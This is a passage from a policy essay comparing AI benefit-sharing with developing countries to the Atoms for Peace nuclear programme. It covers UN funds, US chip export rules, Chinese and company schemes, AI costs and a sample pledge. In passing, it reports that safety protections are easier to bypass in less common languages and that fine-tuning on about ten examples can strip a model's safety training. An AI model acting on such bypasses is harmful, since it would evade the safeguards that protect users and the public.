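One idea in the UN report is for large technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. The UN's Cali Fund, a recent attempt to raise money from companies in this way, asks those that profit from genetic data to give 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover to nature protection. By October 2026 it had collected only $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The UN report cites a more encouraging example, a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other governments collect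 that charge as a tax, so passengers cannot refuse to pay it.

A more dependable model in the report comes from vaccines. Governments signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges so the vaccine programme could spend the money immediately. No government has offered a similar scheme for AI, possibly because it would make it much harder for a donor to back out.

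### American exports and Chinese training

Donald Trump became president four months after the American pledge of $100 million. In 2025 his administration closed the main US aid agency, and in July announced a programme to export American AI instead. Under the programme, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular countries. The government can then help buyers with loans, guarantees and insurance.

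This is a sales programme that sets no target for poor countries and promises them no discount, although cheap loans could matter as much for data centres as they did for reactors. It also started from almost nothing, since the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help countries buy American AI between January 2020 and September 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Buyers have to obey American export controls, which can change quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. A government planning a data centre that spring could not have known whether it would be allowed to import enough chips for it.

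China has promised training, shared infrastructure and a new international organisation. In a September 2024 plan, it offered ten courses and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, and it had held at least two by mid-2025. Its broader action plan of July 2025 includes no funding figure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists the plan alongside China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

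The organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China delivered the institution within a year of proposing it, but it is too early to tell whether members will get compute or money from it.

### Company schemes

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. The company offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and start funds for new businesses. Partner countries would share the cost and invest in Stargate, OpenAI's network of data centres. OpenAI aimed for ten projects in the first phase.

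The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, where companies planned a 1,000 MW data centre and expected the first 200 MW in 2026. Norway and Britain followed, and all three countries are rich. Argentina got a letter of intent in October 2025 for a project of up to $25 billion, but such a letter does not oblige anyone to build.

Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya in 2024, including a data centre and an innovation laboratory in Nairobi. In February 2026 Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030. These sums are larger than most of the public pledges, but companies expect to earn them back from customers. The money will therefore go mainly to countries with reliable electricity and enough paying users, both of which tier 0 countries lack.

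### A say in decisions

In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven international efforts to govern AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that the rich countries of the G7 belonged to all seven, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. Chesterman, who worked on the body's report, adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on its benefits.

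Representation has improved since then. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts began work in February 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Neither can make binding rules, and both depend on voluntary contributions, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Developing countries have gained places in bodies that discuss AI, but the United States, which has the most compute, does not want those bodies to govern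 AI.

### Access in 2026

Finished models have reached developing countries on a large scale, mostly through the market. By January 2025 ChatGPT was available in all but a few countries. Microsoft estimated that about 14 per cent of working-age people in the Global South used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 25 per cent in the Global North. Use was growing in both, but the gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. About two billion people have no internet access and cannot benefit from discounts on AI until they get it.

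Prices for AI subscriptions are falling quickly. In January 2025 ChatGPT cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Dennis and colleagues noted at the time that no leading developer charged less in poorer countries. That August OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, and in November it began offering the plan there free for a year, though a company can end such an offer when it no longer makes business sense.

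Software developers usually pay for the amount of text a model processes. In early 2025 a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, or 17 per cent of average monthly income in Ethiopia. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of this work fell at that rate, it would now take about 0.1 per cent of an Ethiopian user's monthly income. The newest models remain much more expensive, so the models poorer users can afford are about as good as those richer users had a year or two earlier.

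Computing power for AI is far more concentrated than AI use. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, China had about 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining tenth, according to figures collected in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Only 30 countries had public cloud centres with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on.

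Open-weight models partly make up for this. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it without permission. The smaller ones run on ordinary servers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A supplier cannot withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, but the country still relies on foreign companies to release the next one.

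Having a model also doesn't guarantee that a country will benefit from it. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel reported that models perform much worse in many less common languages, and that users can get round safety protections more easily in some of those languages. In its summary of the panel's findings, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that AI tools for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. Good tools of this kind may benefit many countries more than a national AI model would.

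### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries have asked for much more than cheap subscriptions. At the UN in September 2026, they asked for a larger role in writing the rules for AI, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (Khan, 2026) reports that ministers at an investment conference that month called for joint action to avoid the "colonisation" of advanced technology.

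Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, calls open-weight models "one of the most viable pathways to sovereign AI capacity" for the Global South. He opposes restrictions that offer no alternative, because users would turn to smuggled chips or unsupervised providers. But he accepts that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safety protections. He proposes building checks into the chips, overseen by an international body somewhat like the IAEA. This would protect access to models better than a ban, but it would give outsiders some control over the computers meant to make a country independent.

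The most concrete request came from a summit in Barbados in November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, companies and charities fund regional pools of GPUs to guarantee each country a basic amount of compute. Sharing would suit small states that could not fully use a data centre on their own. Members would have to agree on who uses the GPUs and when, and they would need donors to keep paying for replacements, because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

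## How far the nuclear record applies to AI benefit-sharing

Many AI pledges, like Eisenhower's offer of 1953, leave out the amount, the date or the source of the money. They may still turn out differently, because AI and reactors have very different costs and suppliers control them in different ways. Each cause of the nuclear shortfall therefore needs its own comparison with AI.

### What scholars make of the nuclear analogy

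Researchers on AI policy often turn to nuclear history, but mostly for lessons about weapons and safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts them into four subjects: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Delivering benefits to poor countries is not one of the four, although a few of the proposals in these works include it. One such proposal, "NPT+", would combine a limited spread of advanced AI with benefit-sharing and rules on its use.

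Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. They add that governments agreed about the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima but do not agree about those of AI. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the match is not close, because it may show which policies to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals would see an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead as equally unfair.

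Belfield answers the objection about software by pointing out that training the best models takes scarce and visible equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This is a good argument that governments could control advanced AI, but having so few suppliers also makes it easier to withhold the technology from countries that hope to receive it.

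Hatz also reports the objection that nuclear history is a single case. That limits its lessons about arms races, but it matters less for benefit-sharing, because dozens of countries responded to Atoms for Peace and their results differed widely.

### Cost

Most of the cost of nuclear electricity goes to repaying the construction loan, and construction never became reliably cheaper. The Bataan plant's cost per kilowatt rose about eightfold between the first offer and completion.

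AI prices, by contrast, have fallen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, derived Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall from the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They calculate that AI is getting cheaper 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973, which implies that electricity prices fell by about 5 per cent a year.

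The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 5- to 10-fold and cites studies that found falls of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test. Even at 5-fold a year, a $100 bill would fall to $4 in two years.

Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are only a rough guide to the cost of useful work. Readers who commented on their article added that real work includes failed attempts and human checking, and that investors' money may be keeping prices artificially low. A clinic that uses AI still has to pay a nurse to check the answers, so its total costs will not fall 13-fold each year, even if the price of AI does.

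Another problem, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, is that newer models gain some of their ability by doing more computing for every answer, so users pay for it each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that this burden may not last, because the cost of any given level of ability keeps falling.

Developing a leading model is becoming more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the American company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The $3 billion that the UN wants for all developing countries would pay for less than a month of computing at that rate.

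A country that buys its own chips falls somewhere in between, and the repayment formula for reactors also works for chips. The table assumes that a GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the building, and lasts five years.

| Interest rate | Share of time in use | Yearly repayment | Capital cost per hour of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $9,240 | $1.32 |
| 10% | 80% | $10,550 | $1.51 |
| 10% | 45% | $10,550 | $2.68 |

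Doubling the interest rate adds only 14 per cent to the cost of chips, compared with 63 per cent for a reactor with a 30-year loan. Idle time is equally costly for both. Chip owners must also replace their chips after five years, while a reactor can run for decades.

Cost is therefore a poor reason to doubt that AI will reach developing countries as an everyday tool. But the cost of building leading models is still a good reason to doubt that many of these countries will do so, and a national data centre could easily waste a lot of money if too few people use it.

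### Electricity, connections and skills

The smallest reactor that manufacturers would sell was too big for most developing countries' grids. AI computing has no such minimum size. A university can start with ten GPUs, and a thousand GPUs with their cooling draw roughly 1.5 MW, which even Jamaica's grid could have supplied in 1960.

Developing countries instead lack other things, especially internet connections and GPUs that the public can rent. One study that Gomes cites calls countries without such GPUs the "Compute Desert". It found 49 cloud regions with GPUs in the United States and China combined, and 52 in the rest of the world.

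Imported models also lack local knowledge. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes an interview with a policymaker from a developing country who wanted AI for particular fields that let people "use our own language". Somebody has to collect recordings and texts in that language and pay speakers to check the results, and a company has little reason to do so if few of the speakers can afford its product.

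Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare AI with the telephone, a more hopeful precedent. In low-income countries, phones have helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies, without many of the delays that affect other kinds of aid. People could buy phones one at a time, and many can now use AI on the phone they already own. Unlike a reactor, AI can also supply some of the missing skills, for example by translating a manual or helping a technician write a program.

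The nuclear finding about missing complements applies to AI, but a country can start using AI before its infrastructure is complete. If it connects half its clinics, it can use AI in those clinics, whereas a country with half the grid a reactor needed could not install the reactor.

### Substitutes for the real thing

Countries that hoped for electricity from Atoms for Peace mostly got research reactors instead. AI donors can similarly offer training courses, cloud credits or older models in place of the newest systems.

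An older model is a much better substitute than a research reactor was. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. A year-old model does the same kind of work as the newest one, but less well. A powerful consumer GPU costs at least $2,000, more than a year and a half of average income in Ethiopia, but a school or clinic could share one. The delay matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newest model.

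Courses and credits have more in common with the nuclear programme. The AEC counted its foreign trainees but not how many of them found nuclear work at home. China's offer of ten AI courses and seminars is also a count of activity, and graduates will struggle to use what they learned if their home country has no GPUs. When credits run out, recipients have to pay for further use themselves, much as countries had to cover the running costs of reactors that American grants had helped build.

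Radiotherapy machines and sterile insects were small projects compared with a power station, but they helped people because they dealt with a particular problem. Similarly, an older AI model that reads X-rays reliably in a district hospital could do more good than credits for a better model that nobody there has time to use. The experience with research reactors is therefore a useful warning about courses and credits, but applying it to older models would be misleading.

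### Supply that the supplier can withdraw

India and Pakistan both built power stations under agreements that their suppliers later changed. AI users can lose access faster. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can close a customer's account within minutes, and the customer cannot stockpile the service as a utility stores fuel. Chips keep working after delivery, but the terms can still change, as happened with an American export rule in November 2026.

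The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls such exports, put the rule into effect on 19 November, three days after filing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers advanced chips anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than the capacity of about 760 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and that is a small fraction of a large data centre's capacity.

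The rule also applies when the use of chips changes after purchase. An owner who bought chips for local customers may need a licence before renting that much capacity to a Chinese company. Data centres that already rent out that much to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. Qualifying American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt, so a Brazilian company needs permission that an American competitor in Brazil may not need. Developing countries have long objected to this kind of inequality in nuclear trade.

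The rule followed almost two years of uncertainty, with four announcements in 22 months. The Trump administration dropped the Biden administration's chip rule in May 2025, but most of it formally remained in the regulations until November 2026. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed licences for chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad (BIS 2026).

The United States has a reason for its suspicion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The rule is much milder than Canada's treatment of Pakistan in 1976, since buyers can apply for licences and data centres can keep serving local customers. But countries again face new terms because of a supplier's dispute with a third country.

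Of all the nuclear lessons, the danger of relying on one supplier applies most directly to AI. Open-weight models offer some protection against it. A country with a downloaded model and its own chips is in a position similar to Pakistan's when it ran the KANUPP reactor on fuel it made itself. Gomes warns that cheap hosted models do not provide this independence, because they replace dependence on foreign hardware with dependence on a foreign platform.

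### Promises made to outdo a rival

Eisenhower's advisers repeatedly worried that the Soviet Union would offer reactors first. Rivalry is as visible in AI policy. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the administration issued its chip rule on the day President Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". China is offering developing countries training and membership of its new AI organisation.

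Cold War rivalry helped some recipients of nuclear aid. India received its very cheap loan for Tarapur partly because the United States had strategic reasons to help, and Ghana could turn to Moscow. Countries can now compare American and Chinese offers of AI in the same way. But the strongest offers tend to go to countries that matter to the competition between the two powers, in which data centres in Malaysia count for far more than clinics in Malawi.

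Rivals can also come to share an interest in restricting everyone else. The Soviet Union joined the suppliers' private talks in London in 1975, two decades after competing with the United States to impress scientists in Geneva. Hatz describes an argument that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to limit the spread of weapons.

A self-interested donor can still provide lasting help if it keeps needing something from the recipient. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, find that both the IAEA and the international chemical weapons agency use help with peaceful technology to encourage countries to take part. The IAEA's programme has lasted more than 65 years. Rivalry alone is therefore weak evidence that an AI pledge will fail. It matters more whether the donor would still have a reason to pay if the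 rival lost interest.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, whereas building a second reactor costs almost as much as building the first. A donor could therefore give the same model to every country, although each would still need computers to run it. But cheap copying also makes owners reluctant to share. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back from someone who misuses them.

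The American government owned the enriched uranium it offered in the 1950s, but private companies own today's leading AI models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two examples of how much access to an invention depends on its private owner. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Volvo let other carmakers use the three-point seat belt without paying royalties after its engineer Nils Bohlin invented it in 1959. A government's promise of access to AI is worth little unless the company that owns the model has also agreed. Atoms for Peace had a similar problem, since the small export reactor depended on manufacturers that saw little profit in it.

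The most worrying difference is that AGI could reduce demand for the work that poor countries sell. Philippine call centres and related services earned about $38 billion in 2024 and employed some 1.8 million people. If, for illustration, AI cut that income by a tenth, the Philippines would lose $3.8 billion a year, more than the UN's entire proposed fund, though cheap AI would also help Filipinos in other ways. A country that never received a reactor could go on using coal, oil and dams, but a country that receives no benefits from AI could end up poorer than before. A share of AI companies' profits, as in the windfall clause, would be more useful than free access to a chatbot, which would not replace the lost wages.

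### Rewriting a pledge

Suppose that a group of governments and companies promises to expand access to advanced AI in the Global South. Nobody could ever show that they had broken this promise. A more useful version might read:

> From January 2028 to December 2032, 100,000 health workers and teachers in ten named low-income countries will have free use of an AI model no more than 12 months behind the supplier's best public model. The donors will pay the full $260 million into a World Bank trust fund before the service starts. The supplier will not suspend the service because of a dispute with another country. If the service stops for any reason, the fund will pay for a replacement. Auditors chosen by the recipient countries will publish the number of active users each year and compare results with those of similar clinics and schools without the model.

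The AI itself would cost $108 million over the five years at $18 a month per user, the price of moderate use of a leading model in early 2025. The remaining cost is assumed to be about $300 a year per user for devices, internet connections, training and tests in local languages, though this would vary by country. The total is $26 million per country, within the range each vulnerable country would get from an equal share of the UN's fund.

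| Term | Nuclear failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Quantity: 100,000 users in ten named countries | Eisenhower named no amounts or countries, and by early 1957 most developing countries with a research agreement had not ordered a reactor |
| Dates: 2028 to 2032 | A year after the United States adopted its policy of building a small export reactor, it had "only paper plans" |
| Funder: $260 million paid in advance, including money for connections and training | The American government budgeted nothing for power reactor grants, and paid research reactor grants only on completion |
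| Supply guarantee | The United States and Canada changed their terms after India and Pakistan had built their plants |
| Outside audit | The AEC counted agreements and trainees but published no operating hours for reactors in developing countries |

Donors would probably resist the supply guarantee most. Governments want to keep the power to cut off a country that misuses a technology or passes it to a rival, and the IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply failed over this question in the 1980s. An American company cannot promise to ignore a future export rule. It could agree to pay for a replacement, or let a trustee hold a copy of the model's weights for the recipients to use if the service ended. The copy would protect recipients better, but the company would worry about theft and users removing the safety training.

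Companies would also dislike the 12-month limit, because it keeps the gift valuable and therefore expensive to provide. If the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a service that costs $1 million today will cost about $6,000 in two years. Without the limit, a company could sound generous by promising today's model for five years, yet spend almost nothing on it after the second year.

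Finance ministries would object to paying in advance, because most governments set their budgets yearly and want to stay free to change their spending plans. The World Internet Conference suggests setting up AI funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and cites the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, as a precedent. This would create a way to distribute money but no new source of it. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A compulsory levy would provide steadier funding than annual donations, but the companies paying it would have strong reasons to oppose it.

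The quantity and dates are easier to accept, though they would make a failure obvious. Donors are also used to publishing numbers of users, but they would be warier of comparing clinics with and without AI, because the comparison might show that the money had achieved little. Some recipient governments would also be reluctant, since poor results could embarrass their ministries.

The donors could also let each country take its $26 million in cash. A health ministry could then hire nurses instead, and the number of countries that still chose AI would be good evidence of how much they valued it. Companies would strongly resist this option, because they can supply their own services for much less than the list price but would have to pay the full amount in cash.
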